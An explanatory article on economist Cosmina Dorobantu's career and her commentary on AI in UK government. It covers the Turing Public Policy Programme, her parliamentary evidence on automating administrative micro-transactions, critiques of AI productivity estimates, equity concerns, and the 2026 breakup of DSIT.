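# Cosmina Dorobantu's public talks and commentary on UK AI policy and state capacity

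## Who is Cosmina Dorobantu, and where has she spoken about AI in government?

Cosmina Dorobantu is an economist who works on how governments can use artificial intelligence (AI) and should govern it. She co-founded the Public Policy Programme at the Alan Turing Institute, a research group that advised British ministries, regulators, councils and police forces on AI from 2018. She is now Co-Director of the Data Science Institute at the London School of Economics (LSE). Her commentary on the UK is mostly about state capacity, meaning a government's ability to carry out its aims. With AI, that ability depends on the government's skills, data, systems and organisation.

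The public record is small, and much of it is joint work with Helen Margetts, the political scientist who directed the Turing programme, so attribution and dates are important.

### From Google to LSE

Dorobantu began her career at Google, according to APPG AI's *AI & Government* (2025), the transcript of a meeting in Parliament at which she gave evidence. She spent five years there working on investment and business strategy for Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa. She told the meeting that she then did a doctorate, using data from online platforms to uncover patterns in digital trade, and that this work showed her how much such datasets could help with questions that matter to the public sector. Her doctorate is in economics, from Oxford.

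According to *Cosmina Dorobantu*, an undated speaker profile from the technology festival CogX, Dorobantu worked with the European Commission, using Google's data to measure what was holding back cross-border online shopping in the EU. CogX calls this the first use of Google data to inform policy design at EU level.

She also co-founded Aurora Energy Research, a firm that models energy markets, and served as an executive director. The International Growth Centre, a research centre where she is a senior adviser, places Aurora after Google in its profile, *Cosmina Dorobantu*. None of her biographies gives dates for her time at Google, her doctorate or the founding of Aurora.

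Dorobantu joined the Alan Turing Institute in January 2018 to set up its public policy research, according to *Cosmina Dorobantu*, a biography from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank. The Turing is the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and is legally an independent charity. A letter from the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the Prime Minister, led to its creation, according to the government case study *How expert advice inspired the national centre for data science*.

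Accounts differ slightly on who founded the programme. Announcing a post for Margetts, LSE (2026) wrote that she "founded and directed" it, without mentioning a co-founder. On its pages about Dorobantu, LSE credits both women, as Dorobantu herself does, and joint founding is better supported. Dorobantu was deputy director until at least May 2021 and co-director by 2022. Pearson writes in *The Risk of Inequity is Always There, Wherever You've Got AI*, an interview with Margetts, that Margetts was director until June 2025.

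By that month Dorobantu was already Senior Adviser to LSE's Data Science Institute and a Visiting Professor in Practice. LSE (2025) announced her full appointment as Professor in Practice on 16 September 2025, with a brief to help shape a new Global Institute for Technology and Society. On 22 June 2026 the school named Margetts as Director of the Data Science Institute and Dorobantu as Co-Director. According to a listing for a July event, Dorobantu's new post starts in September 2026.

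Alongside these jobs, she has held several advisory posts. LSE's *Professor Cosmina Dorobantu* lists the Mayor of London's data board, the AI Public-Private Forum of the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, and the Trade and Economy Panel of the Department for International Trade. It also mentions her advice to the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science on long-term strategy. In March 2025 she received the first AI and Robotics Research Community Award.

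LSE (2026) reported Dorobantu's latest appointment on 6 July. She joined the College of Experts of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the ministry responsible for AI policy and digital government. Nearly 1,200 people applied to the College, whose members volunteer up to five days a year for tasks ranging from a short conversation to a peer review.

Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026) reported that Andy Burnham, on becoming prime minister, announced he would break up DSIT and divide its work among three departments. This made the timing of Dorobantu's appointment awkward, as the news of it came only sixteen days before the Cabinet Office published its fact sheet on the reorganisation, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), on 22 July. The Institute for Government, a think tank, objected that the new AI minister's responsibilities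 would be split between two departments, neither of which houses the Government Digital Service. Nearly everything Dorobantu has said about UK government predates this change.

### The Public Policy Programme

Dorobantu and Margetts launched the programme in May 2018. They met hundreds of policymakers and asked which questions worried them most, why they could not answer those questions, and what data and expertise they had. This account comes from Dorobantu's slides for a 2020 talk at a European Commission winter school, *Rethink government with data science and AI* (online copy dated 2022).

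Four aims came out of the meetings. The programme would use data science and AI to inform policy and improve public services. It would also build ethical foundations for using the technology in policymaking and contribute to the policy that governs it. The Turing paid for the team, partly with money from UK Research and Innovation, the state research funder. Dorobantu told UKAuthority, a news site on public sector technology, that this funding gave the team enough flexibility to respond fairly quickly to government bodies and do some projects for free.

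Her biographies give different figures for the programme's size, mostly because they count different things. In autumn 2019 a core team of seven ran the programme, and its job was to link government to the Turing's wider community of researchers. More than 65 academics from 10 universities were then working on over 25 projects. In May 2021, *AI for policy* (Dorobantu and Margetts, 2021) gave a figure of 70+ researchers, which probably includes people on other payrolls. The ITIF biography counts the two groups separately, with 40+ full-time employees and 70+ affiliated researchers. That biography is undated. It lists an event from April 2024, but the text may well be older, because it gives Aurora 200 employees and the January 2025 biography gives over 600.

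The page for a 2022 talk, Fundación Rafael del Pino's *Rethinking Government with AI*, gives a figure of 50+ for full-time researchers alone. LSE's figure in September 2025 was more than 55, though the wording ("brought together") could mean a peak or a total over the years.

The client numbers have a similar problem. By autumn 2019, 70 public sector organisations had asked the programme for help: 13 government departments, 8 non-ministerial departments, 26 agencies and other public bodies, 9 local authorities, 8 police forces and 6 "high profile groups". Eight of the 70 were regulators. The programme had helped more than 80 organisations by May 2021 and over 100 by January 2025, when Dorobantu included the United Nations and the Council of Europe in the count. Because the 2019 figure counts organisations that asked for help rather than those that received it, it can't be compared directly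 with the later ones to measure growth.

LSE, her employer, calls this the world's largest programme of research on AI for the public sector but offers no comparison to support the claim. The programme co-produced guidance with the Information Commissioner's Office on explaining AI decisions, and in December 2024 the Turing reported that the Council of Europe had adopted the programme's method for assessing the human rights risks of AI systems.

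### Her talks and commentary

The fullest continuous text in Dorobantu's own words is her evidence of 20 January 2025 to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI). All-party groups are informal cross-party bodies that MPs and peers run, unlike select committees, which Parliament appoints to scrutinise government. Dorobantu was the only academic researcher among six witnesses, most of whom came from technology suppliers and consultancies. She chose to answer the question of where AI can make government more efficient.

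The group's secretariat published only selected parts of the discussion in the transcript. After her remarks, it added a summary and a list of "action points" in its own words. Those pages are a paraphrase, so quotations from them would not be her words.

LSE also describes her as an expert witness to UK parliamentary committees, but names no committee, date or inquiry. There is no known transcript of her giving evidence to a select committee. LSE may be counting the APPG session as a committee hearing, or she may have appeared at hearings that haven't been identified.

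Two interviews clearly attribute quotes to Dorobantu. Trendall (2019) interviewed her and Margetts about ethics and investment for the trade magazine *Civil Service World* and quoted each of them separately. The UKAuthority interview is undated, but in it she describes ongoing work with the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, which the government abolished in February 2023, so it probably dates from 2022. The winter school slides are also hers, but they don't include what she said while presenting them.

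LSE's repository lists eight publications by Dorobantu, all co-authored, six of them with Margetts. They include *Rethink government with AI*, a 2019 comment piece in *Nature* by Margetts and Dorobantu, and a September 2025 blog post on why AI needs social science. *How to Build Progressive Public Services with Data Science and Artificial Intelligence*, by Margetts, Dorobantu and Jonathan Bright, is a short version of a 2024 article by the same three. These texts don't show who wrote which sentence, so any claim in them belongs to all the authors.

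Recordings fall somewhere in between. The same three authors discussed their article with host Alan Renwick in *AI and Public Services* (2025), an episode of the podcast UCL Uncovering Politics, where a listener can at least tell the speakers apart. The same is true of an ITIF panel in April 2024 and of LSE's *AI, technology and society* (2025), a panel with Margetts and Marion Dumas chaired by LSE's president, Larry Kramer.

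Dorobantu sometimes chaired events herself. Her best-known guest was Lila Ibrahim, Chief Operating Officer of Google DeepMind, who spoke at the LSE Festival on 20 June 2025. Ibrahim's job covers the company's partnerships, ethics, legal affairs and government relations. LSE's *Visions for the future with Lila Ibrahim* (2025) describes the event, recorded at just under 55 minutes, as a presentation of Ibrahim's vision of AI's future. The description shows that Dorobantu chaired, but not that she shares DeepMind's outlook or that the two discussed the British state. On 21 June, according to LSE's *DSI public events archive*, she chaired a session on big data for public good, with Margetts among the speakers.

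In 2026 her public work moved towards jobs. LSE (2026) announced in February that she and Margetts would lead a Global Forum on AI and the Social Sciences, with $2 million from the MacArthur Foundation, a US charity. In a statement, she promised discussions "grounded in evidence" that would lead to concrete commitments. The first forum, on AI and labour markets, took place in September. LSE's *Global Forum for AI and the Social Sciences* links to recordings and two reports she co-wrote, one on AI's quantitative effects on labour markets and one on the quality of work. In July she was due to chair a discussion with the *Financial Times* journalist Sarah O'Connor about O'Connor's book on technology and work, according to LSE's *We are not machines* (2026). Most of her commentary on AI in government dates from between 2019 and early 2025.

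| Date | Venue | Her role | Subject | What survives, and whose words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *Nature* | Co-author | Using data for responsive, efficient and fair services | Article by Margetts and Dorobantu; joint |
| 18 October 2019 | *Civil Service World* | Interviewee, with Margetts | AI ethics and investment in public services | Article by Trendall; her own quoted words |
| 2020 | European Commission winter school | Speaker | Data science and AI for policymakers | Slides by Dorobantu; her own, in outline |
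| 26 May 2021 | Foundation for Science and Technology blog | Co-author | People working with AI on policy | Post by Dorobantu and Margetts; joint |
| 2022 | Fundación Rafael del Pino, Spain | Speaker | Rethinking government with AI | Event page with a biography; shows only that she took part |
| Undated, probably 2022 | UKAuthority | Interviewee | The Public Policy Programme | Article; her own quoted words |
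| 16 April 2024 | ITIF panel | Participant | Uptake of AI in the UK public sector | Recording; several speakers |
| 2024 | *The Political Quarterly* | Co-author | Progressive public services with AI | Article and short version by Margetts and colleagues; joint |
| 20 January 2025 | APPG AI, Committee Room 1, House of Lords | Witness | Where AI can make government more efficient | Edited transcript; her own words |
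| 13 February 2025 | UCL Uncovering Politics podcast | Guest, with Margetts and Bright | AI and public services | Audio, 43 minutes; several speakers |
| 20 June 2025 | LSE Festival, Sheikh Zayed Theatre | Chair | Lila Ibrahim on the future of AI | LSE listing, video and podcast; mainly Ibrahim's views |
| 21 June 2025 | LSE Festival, Marshall Building | Chair | Big data for public good | LSE listing; shows only that she took part |
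| 29 September 2025 | LSE British Politics and Policy blog | Co-author | Why AI needs social science | Post in LSE's repository; joint with Margetts |
| 24 November 2025 | LSE public panel | Speaker, with Dumas and Margetts | AI and the social sciences | LSE video; several speakers |
| 12 February 2026 | LSE announcement | Co-lead of the new forum | Launch of the Global Forum | Short statement in LSE's notice; her own words |
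| 21 July 2026 | Space House, London | Chair | Sarah O'Connor's *We Are Not Machines* | LSE listing; shows only that LSE billed her |
| 16–17 September 2026 | Global Forum, LSE | Co-lead | AI and labour markets | LSE recordings and two reports; the reports are joint |

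## Where does she think AI can help government?

In her evidence to APPG AI in January 2025, Dorobantu said that the scope for gains from AI in the UK public sector is, in theory, huge, because the sector employs almost 6 million people and produces 20% of the country's economic output. To find where those gains could be made in practice, she asked what government does day to day and identified three very large tasks: communicating with the public, conferring rights on individual citizens, and making policy decisions.

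The tasks roughly follow a distinction from her 2024 article with Margetts and Bright. The first two are about services productivity, which is how much public service the state delivers, and how well, for the staff time and money it spends. The third is about policy productivity, which is how far policy and budget decisions achieve the government's aims for the money spent.

### Communicating with the public

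Dorobantu told the group that since the launch of ChatGPT, many public bodies had asked the Turing about using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to communicate with citizens. Officials mostly wanted help with existing work, such as answering queries, summarising consultation responses and writing press releases. She thought careful design could bring important efficiency gains, but she gave no figure and spent most of her time on the difficulties. She said government has to work out where it already holds high-quality content that these tools can build on, and keep agencies from each building their own tool to summarise consultations.

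She also wanted agencies to think beyond their current tasks. She said generative AI makes it possible for the first time to create feedback loops between the public and government. Margetts and colleagues describe how this might work. A language model could ask people a simple question as they use a service, such as what their biggest problem is in getting to see a GP, and government could analyse the answers centrally.

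### Small steps instead of whole processes

The second task covers decisions on residency, citizenship, licences, passports and benefits. Large parts of the public sector hope to automate these processes from end to end, and Dorobantu said she sees a lot of public backlash and poor design in projects with this aim. She named no examples. Connected by Data, a campaign group on data governance, mentions two similar scandals in its critique *Saving money with AI in the UK public sector*. These are Australia's robodebt and the Dutch child benefit affair, which brought down the Dutch government, though in both cases the state was looking for fraud and overpayments rather than granting a right.

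She advises treating any administrative process as "a string of micro-transactions". Two steps in a passport application, for example, are validating the photo and cross-checking the text on the form. AI can do both while an official remains responsible for the case.

She didn't explain why this is safer, but the passport example suggests some reasons. Checking whether a photo meets the rules is a narrow task, and officials can test the software on thousands of past applications. If it wrongly rejects a photo, the applicant can send another. Doubts about someone's nationality are harder to test for, and a mistake does the applicant far more harm. A system that automates the whole process handles both kinds of question, and it might refuse an application before anyone has looked at it.

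In the 2024 article, Margetts and colleagues also want AI to take over work that staff find unfulfilling and time-consuming, and they argue that public services are in too poor a state for job cuts.

Dorobantu said the difficulty is getting officials excited about checking photos, which "is not the stuff that dreams are made of" and won't make the front pages.

### Where the billion transactions come from

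For this task she did give figures, saying that central government completes about one billion micro-transactions a year and that 120 million of them have very high automation potential. She credited these numbers to a study that "we" did, and they match those in *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (Straub, Hashem and colleagues, 2024). Dorobantu is not one of the paper's eight authors, but all eight, including Margetts and Bright, belonged to the Public Policy Programme, so "we" must mean the programme.

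Straub and colleagues began with 377 online services from 57 central government organisations. They found transaction volumes for 118 services, mostly in government performance data that ends in 2017, and estimated the other 259 from visits to each service's web page. Recorded figures account for 866 million of the total 965 million transactions a year, so errors in the estimates matter less than the age of the data.

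More than 600 million of the 965 million transactions come from a single service, "Check if a vehicle is taxed", partly because number plate cameras run the check automatically. Very little of that is work AI could take over from staff. The more useful figure is the 143 million transactions that pass through 201 services in which government has to make a decision.

To score those services, the researchers read each one's web pages and picked the tasks staff would have to do from 193 standard descriptions in an international classification of occupations. The average service involved 7.1 tasks. They labelled each task routine or non-routine and scored each service by the share of its tasks that were routine. Following earlier work in labour economics, they called a service highly automatable if it scored at least 0.75. Of the 201 services, 149 met this threshold, and they handled 84% of the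 143 million transactions, or about 120 million.

Driving services were the most automatable topic. Benefits were among the least automatable, which is awkward for Dorobantu's argument because entitlement to a benefit is one of the rights she listed.

The paper calculates that saving one minute on each of 120 million transactions would free 2 million hours. A full-time worker does about 1,693 hours a year (36.4 hours a week for 46.5 weeks), so this equals roughly 1,180 years of work, rounded to 1,200 in the paper. The abstract applies the saving to all the complex transactions, but there are 143 million of those, which would give about 1,400 years. The one-minute saving is an unmeasured assumption used to show scale. Connected by Data valued the saving at about £29 million a year, using an administrative assistant's salary of around £24,000.

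Dorobantu applied the study's totals to the steps within transactions, but the study counted whole transactions. Straub and colleagues define a transaction as an exchange between a member of the public and a government body that leaves a digital record, so a passport application is one transaction and the photo check is a task inside it. The short version of the 2024 article does the same as Dorobantu, but a blog post on the article by the same three authors, Margetts and colleagues, correctly refers to one billion "citizen-facing transactions".

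So her figure probably understates the number of steps. At 7.1 tasks each, the 143 million decision-based transactions alone would contain about a billion tasks, which matches her total only by coincidence. This estimate is rough, because the busiest services may involve fewer tasks than average. The 120 million figure counts applications to services where at least three quarters of the tasks are routine, and the remaining tasks may still need judgement. It doesn't measure how many steps AI could take over, and the researchers had no data on how many steps machines already perform.

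None of this weakens the case for small steps, and the study contains a good argument for them that Dorobantu didn't use. Because government services change so often, Straub and colleagues advise automating general procedures instead of particular services. For example, more than 100 of the 201 services involved checking the accuracy of information, so a tool that does this well could remain useful after any one of those services changed or ended.

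### Policy productivity and the Colombian budget

On the third task, Dorobantu told APPG AI that more than 52,000 policy decisions go into allocating over a trillion pounds of public money each year. She wanted economic models that use the data people and companies now generate daily. Such models could examine, for example, whether a local economy can absorb the spare capacity if a big company closes, where skills are short, and which workers could most easily retrain. She named no difficulty with this task, but she had said in the earlier UKAuthority interview that just getting the data for a project was still a problem.

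On policy productivity, Margetts and colleagues say in the joint article that research on Colombia shows that using data science to optimise 10% of public funds can improve a government's performance against its targets by up to 50%. The short version of the article doesn't name the research, but it probably comes from the group around Omar Guerrero, who led computational social science at the Turing. Castañeda, Guerrero and Ruiz (2024) describe the method in *How Likely Are We to Achieve the SDGs at the Current Pace?*, a brief on Colombia's progress towards the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, but the 10% and 50% figures aren't in it.

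Their model simulates the people who make and carry out a budget. A central authority divides money among programmes, each linked to an indicator such as secondary school enrolment. The official running each programme then decides how efficiently to use the money. Good results improve the official's reputation, but the official can also gain from wasting money, at some risk of punishment. An indicator is more likely to improve when officials use the money properly, and progress on one indicator can help or hold back others. The authority and the officials learn from each round and adjust. The researchers calibrated the model on Colombian data for 2000–2022 and then used it to simulate later years.

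At the current pace, 18% of the indicators reached their targets by 2030. Increasing the whole budget by 20% raised the share only to 20%, because many indicators barely responded to extra money. According to an endnote in the brief, moving money between indicators worked better in further simulations than adding more, but budget laws restrict such moves in practice.

The gains are therefore modelled rather than observed. According to UNDP's *Supercharging sustainable development with a new Policy Priority Tool from the Turing*, the UN's development agency has deployed the tool in two Latin American countries, but deployment alone does not show that a government moved its money and got better results. Britain would also need suitable data. Colombia had labelled its 2020–2022 budgets by development target, but the researchers still had to extrapolate backwards for earlier years.

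MacArthur, Dorobantu and Margetts set a stricter test for models like this in *Resilient government requires data science reform* (2022). They argued that models which only describe patterns in data should not determine policy, and that governments should prefer models that include causal mechanisms. The Colombian model partly meets this test. Castañeda and colleagues caution that the links between their indicators are not causal, and they locate cause and effect in the decisions of the simulated officials. The reliability of the results therefore depends on how closely real officials behave like the simulated ones.

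### The same idea in earlier talks and articles

Of her three tasks, policy has appeared in her work the longest. In *Could AI be the only way to deliver truly personalised citizen services?*, Flood (2019) reported on the *Nature* comment by Margetts and Dorobantu, who thought AI could personalise services, improve forecasts and simulate policies before government tried them. One example was the Bank of England's modelling of the housing market to see what effects measures against financial risk might have.

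Dorobantu's slides for the 2020 winter school list five tasks for data science and AI: simulation, measurement, prediction, personalisation, and ethics and governance. Simulation comes first and gets the most explanation. One example is traffic modelling, where the old method was to estimate density from population, roads and the economy, and the new one is to model every vehicle. Another, which she took from the researcher Rob Axtell, is a replica of the US private sector with 120 million workers and 6 million firms, on which policymakers could experiment "without hurting anyone". The slides also include an early version of the budget model.

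In the UKAuthority interview, probably from 2022, she complained that epidemic models and economic models had been kept separate during the pandemic. She wanted general models that would show how health measures affect the economy and how economic measures affect health. She said health spending can also affect education and the labour market, and that people aren't good at keeping track of all these effects in their heads. "That's a key example of what we need machines to do for us," she said. Judging by its title, her 2022 talk for the Fundación Rafael del Pino may have covered similar topics.

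Her view of predictions about individuals is one of two things that changed over the years. The *Nature* comment suggested that algorithms might identify children at risk, and the 2020 slides open with early intervention for such children as a possible benefit. By the time of the UKAuthority interview, she was "nowhere near convinced" that the data or tools were good enough. She explained that minorities are over-represented in councils' records, and that the records leave out the good things in a child's family life. Her 2025 evidence doesn't mention the idea.

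The other change concerns routine work. In 2022 MacArthur and colleagues wanted governments to use AI for what people can't do well, and criticised the habit of cutting costs by automating what people can do well. Three years later Dorobantu urged officials to automate photo checks. The two positions are partly compatible, since APPG AI had asked about efficiency and she ended by saying the three areas have potential "if efficiency gains are the ultimate goal". But the emphasis differs, and the 2022 article reads as a warning against making efficiency the goal.

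### How good is the evidence for savings?

Dorobantu did not give APPG AI an estimate of savings in pounds, but the joint article quotes one of £40 billion a year from the AI company Faculty and the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank. Connected by Data traced how they seem to have reached it. The public sector spends £176 billion a year on staff, and government analysts had found that AI could automate about a third of tasks. A third of the pay bill is roughly £58 billion, and subtracting an estimate of costs leaves £40 billion.

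The £40 billion estimate is far higher than the £29 million one. To save £40 billion on the study's 120 million transactions, at the same clerical salary, AI would have to remove about 23 hours of work from each one. The estimates differ in scope, since Straub and colleagues left out the NHS, the police and councils, and counted only new applications. But the £40 billion estimate assumes that a third of tasks translates into a third of the pay bill, and nothing in the transaction study supports that.

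In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, published a briefing on claims like these. According to Markson's summary, *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (2026), most studies measure time or money saved without checking whether services got better, and many savings estimates leave out the lifetime cost of the technology. In *Measuring up* (2026), an article on the research, the institute's Imogen Parker gave the example of social workers who thought AI transcription could leave them more time for the people they help, while some managers implied that they might use the time saved to increase caseloads. She also criticised studies that break jobs into tasks from a database and use AI to judge which tasks it could do, often without asking the workers.

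The transaction study does fairly well on some of these points. People, not AI, matched tasks to services, public research money paid for the work, and the team declared no competing interests. It does badly on others. The team worked from web pages, without collaborating with the departments that run the services. They weighted every task equally because they had no data on how long each one takes, and they didn't include costs. The study is a decent guide to where to look for savings, but it doesn't show how large they would be.

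The UK government has said that the time savings in its 20,000-person trial were self-reported, and Parker points out that people are very poor at judging how they use their time. Measuring the savings better would mean observing particular processes before and after AI is introduced. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* commissioned the Turing to work on this with the Department for Transport, so that the department could choose uses of generative AI and measure the resulting gains.

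### Do small steps still make sense for AI agents?

Dorobantu told APPG AI that small steps were where AI could bring substantial gains "at the moment". At the same meeting, Morgan Rees of the consultancy Capgemini predicted that the next models would take actions as well as process text, and so could automate hard tasks. Rees's example was a system that finds undeclared swimming pools and then starts legal proceedings by itself. AI agents in 2026 can work through long chains of steps with little supervision, so Rees was right about capability and Dorobantu's remark is out of date.

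The study's scores have dated for the same reason, since they assume that machines can do only routine tasks. Straub and colleagues already had doubts about this in 2024. They rated how far generative AI might help with 20 low-scoring services, and rated 14 as medium and one as high. Today 120 million is probably too low an estimate of what is technically possible.

Her other reason for caution was the record of whole-process projects, and it still applies even with better models. Suppose an agent handles a seven-step application and gets each step right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors. It would make a mistake in about 0.7% of cases, or some 840,000 a year across 120 million applications. Officials make mistakes too, and the study doesn't give their error rate, so an agent might well do better. But someone has to notice and correct the errors, which is easier when a person sees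 the case before the decision goes out.

The argument for limiting AI to small steps is now weak for driving licence renewals, if mistakes can be corrected quickly. It is still about as strong as it was in January 2025 for appeals against visa decisions, which are among the least automatable services in the study.

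## What safeguards and skills does she say government needs?

Dorobantu wants officials to ask whether they should build an AI system before they ask whether it would work. In October 2019 she told Trendall (2019) that public bodies were increasingly bringing the Turing ethical questions as well as technical ones. For instance, budget cuts had left councils short of social workers, and they were looking to machine learning to identify children at risk. She said someone could certainly write such an algorithm, though people disagreed about how accurate it could be. The more important question, she said, was "whether you should write that algorithm in the first place".

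She didn't think many of these organisations were equipped to answer. In a council, the question usually went to the person who ran the IT system, who couldn't settle it. Her main safeguard therefore depends partly on staffing, since a council can't turn a project down on good grounds unless someone there can weigh them.

Her joint *Nature* comment and her winter school slides, from the same period, were more favourable to such algorithms, so she seems to have been both hopeful and doubtful about them for a while before becoming mainly doubtful.

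### Ethics guidance and the money to follow it

In June 2019 the Office for Artificial Intelligence and the Government Digital Service (GDS) published a guide to using AI in the public sector. It covers how to assess, plan and manage a use of AI, and how to do so ethically and safely. Dorobantu's colleague David Leslie wrote the part on ethics and safety for the Turing. He asks teams to hold each project to four principles (fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency) and to record who is responsible at each stage.

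Dorobantu said the programme had run citizens' juries for its joint guidance with the Information Commissioner's Office, to find out what kind of explanation people would want when an AI system informs a decision about them.

All of this costs money, and she told Trendall that officials who see AI as a way to save money won't invest enough to make it work. "I think the resources need to follow the enthusiasm," she said. She didn't repeat the warning in her 2025 evidence to APPG AI, in which she answered a question about efficiency.

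### Can AI expose human bias?

Dorobantu and Margetts opened their 2021 blog post with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They thought such contests had taught the public to see AI as a race against the human brain, and that it was more useful to ask how people and machines could complement each other. One of their examples was online hate speech, where models do significantly better when human annotators work alongside them.

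They agreed with critics that machine learning had led to invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination in criminal justice and child protection. They proposed making ethics part of the science from the design stage onwards. They wrote that AI systems can learn people's biases, but that systems with ethics built in could also help uncover and address those biases, and that this "could be AI's most important contribution to the public good".

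The post doesn't explain how bias would be uncovered. Margetts had outlined this to Trendall two years earlier, saying that digital records make it possible to check whether courts sentence people, or employers hire them, differently because of race or gender. Nobody had the data to do this before. It is plausible where the records contain the decision, the person's group and enough detail to compare similar cases. It works less well where the bias is in who gets recorded at all, which was Dorobantu's own later objection to councils' data on children. Someone with authority would also still have to change the decisions after a bias was found. The claim is still mostly a hope, because the post gives no example of a public body doing this.

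### The equity argument

In their 2024 article in *The Political Quarterly*, Margetts and colleagues treat inequity as the main danger of AI in public services. One reason is that some people may be unable to use a service that moves to a chatbot. During the pandemic, over a million children and their families lacked an adequate device or connection at home. Another reason is biased outcomes, since people's prejudices can enter a system at any stage from design to deployment.

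The third concern is wages. The authors cite research finding that replacing workers with technology, without training to soften the effect, explains 50–70% of the increase in US wage inequality between 1980 and 2016. They think AI is very likely to reinforce the trend. The figure covers the whole US economy and predates large language models, so it is weak evidence about British public services. It does suggest watching for cases where government uses AI to replace staff and does little for those it replaces.

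They borrow their alternative, a "pro-human" direction for AI, from the economist Daron Acemoglu. It has five parts:

1. AI should help public sector workers provide better services, rather than automate whole decisions and replace people.
2. In policymaking, it should do what people do badly, such as combining data and expertise from different fields to deal with connected problems.
3. Government should restart a central effort on digital inclusion.
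4. It should tackle bias in both systems and training data, using an ethical framework like the one in the official guidance.
5. It should use language models to collect feedback from citizens and analyse it centrally.

For the third part, they cite an estimate that spending £1.4 billion on digital skills and inclusion could bring £13.7 billion in economic benefits. The estimate comes from research for the Good Things Foundation, a digital inclusion charity that has an interest in the result. The fifth part depends on the third because if government asks for feedback while people use online services, it won't hear from those who can't get online, and it might then improve the services only for everyone else.

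The first part is hard to reconcile with the £40 billion a year in savings that the same article quotes, because that estimate starts from the public sector pay bill. A government can cut its pay bill only by employing fewer people or paying them less. It could instead keep the staff and use the time saved to improve services, as the authors want, but the gain wouldn't then appear as money in the Treasury's accounts. Margetts, speaking for herself, told Pearson that AI can lead to job losses, though she expected parts of jobs to disappear more often than whole ones.

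All three authors discussed the article on UCL Uncovering Politics in February 2025. The programme notes mention fairness, equity and past failures of public sector IT, but they don't attribute views to individual guests, so they don't show what Dorobantu thinks.

*From passports to policymaking*, a sponsored article that she and Margetts wrote for the Labour news site LabourList in August 2025, is a better guide to her later position. Most of it repeats her APPG AI evidence almost word for word, but it has a new ending about inequity and adoption. They cite surveys in which people with low incomes or few digital skills see less benefit in AI and have more concerns about it. They argue that services improve only if citizens use them, so a government that ignores those concerns would lose some of its productivity gains as well as treating people unfairly. This argument is more practical than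 the one based on American wages, and probably more persuasive to a minister.

### Why government lacks the skills

Margetts and colleagues rely on the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending for Parliament, for their account of what is wrong inside government. The NAO's 2021 and 2023 reports identified weak capability and legacy systems as core challenges. They also found that generalist leaders make most decisions on digital change and lack the expertise to understand the problems fully.

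Legacy systems are old computer systems that departments still depend on. The authors trace them to the 1970s, when designers modelled them on filing cabinets. They can find one person's record, but they make it hard to analyse millions of records together, as AI requires.

In a blog post on the article, Margetts and colleagues explain how the problems make each other worse. For 50 years government has hired large contractors, known as systems integrators, to build custom systems under long and expensive contracts. These contracts gradually stripped agencies of expertise, while the contractors kept influence over the systems they had built. Government now also depends on Silicon Valley companies for cloud computing and language models.

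The diagnosis still largely holds. According to a University of Nottingham briefing (2025), the government's own review that year found that 47% of central government services were not digitised. In May 2026, the think tank Re:State was still calling legacy systems a "deadweight" (Horton, 2026, *Public sector reform ‘will stall’ without legacy IT overhaul*). Dorobantu and Margetts had warned in LabourList that government-wide deals with AI giants wouldn't fix this.

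### A digital centre, assembled and then divided

The article's first recommendation is a Digital Government Centre in DSIT, with a director-general in charge and a dedicated minister for public services innovation. It would bring together GDS, which ran government websites; the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), which led digital policy; and the Incubator for AI (i.AI), which builds tools. All three had been part of the Cabinet Office, according to DSIT's *GDS response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee Call for Evidence*.

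The article did not cause the merger. *Shaping a new digital centre of government* (Middleton, 2024) dates the announcement to July 2024, and the article's authors wrote in August that their first recommendation was already part of the government's plans. By August 2025, Dorobantu and Margetts were calling the enlarged GDS a strong digital centre. Margetts also called it strong when speaking to Pearson, but said that Labour still had to think about where to build expertise, and complained that people always talk about productivity gains and not about the investment needed.

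Then the new prime minister broke up DSIT. In changes the Cabinet Office announced in July 2026, GDS moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). The Cabinet Office took AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, while a new AI Taskforce went to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which also houses No. 10. The original merger still stands, so i.AI is part of GDS. But the authors also wanted the centre to draw on the AI Security Institute's expertise, and the people who build government's AI tools now work in a different department from both the institute and those responsible for getting officials to use the tools.

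There is a reasonable case for the move. At the APPG AI session, Hugh Eaton, an adviser to the Ministry of Defence and a former Microsoft executive, noted that the government had assigned DSIT 44 of the 50 recommendations in its AI Opportunities Action Plan. DSIT was one of the smallest ministries, and Eaton couldn't see how it would cope. Putting AI adoption next to the prime minister might provide the authority DSIT lacked.

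Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, replies that GDS struggled to carry out digital transformation when it was in the Cabinet Office, so being close to the prime minister does not guarantee success. She admits that DSIT had little influence at first but thinks it was starting to establish itself. Her argument is stronger on disruption, because every reorganisation takes up time that specialists would otherwise spend on their work. It is too early to tell whose argument is stronger on authority.

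### Departments, citizens and staff

The second recommendation is that every large department and agency appoint a digital specialist at the highest level, such as director-general. In the blog post, each appointee would lead a departmental digital centre, which would borrow staff from the main one and adapt i.AI's products to local needs. This answers the NAO's point about generalists, because a specialist of that rank could stop a bad project that a junior one could only advise against.

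Government already has a head of the digital and data profession, but that role covers the whole civil service. Susannah Storey, the top official at DCMS, took over the role from Emran Mian in the reorganisation, according to Civil Service World's *DCMS perm sec Susannah Storey becomes head of digital and data profession* (2026). A single head of profession can set standards for specialists everywhere but can't sit in on each department's decisions, so the role doesn't replace the posts the authors proposed.

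For citizens, Margetts and colleagues want a unit inside the digital centre that "owns" digital access. It would collect data on who is excluded, monitor what exclusion costs and find out what works. They say government should treat access to devices, skills and connections as a critical public service. In August 2025, Dorobantu and Margetts asked the government to integrate its digital inclusion plan with its plans for AI.

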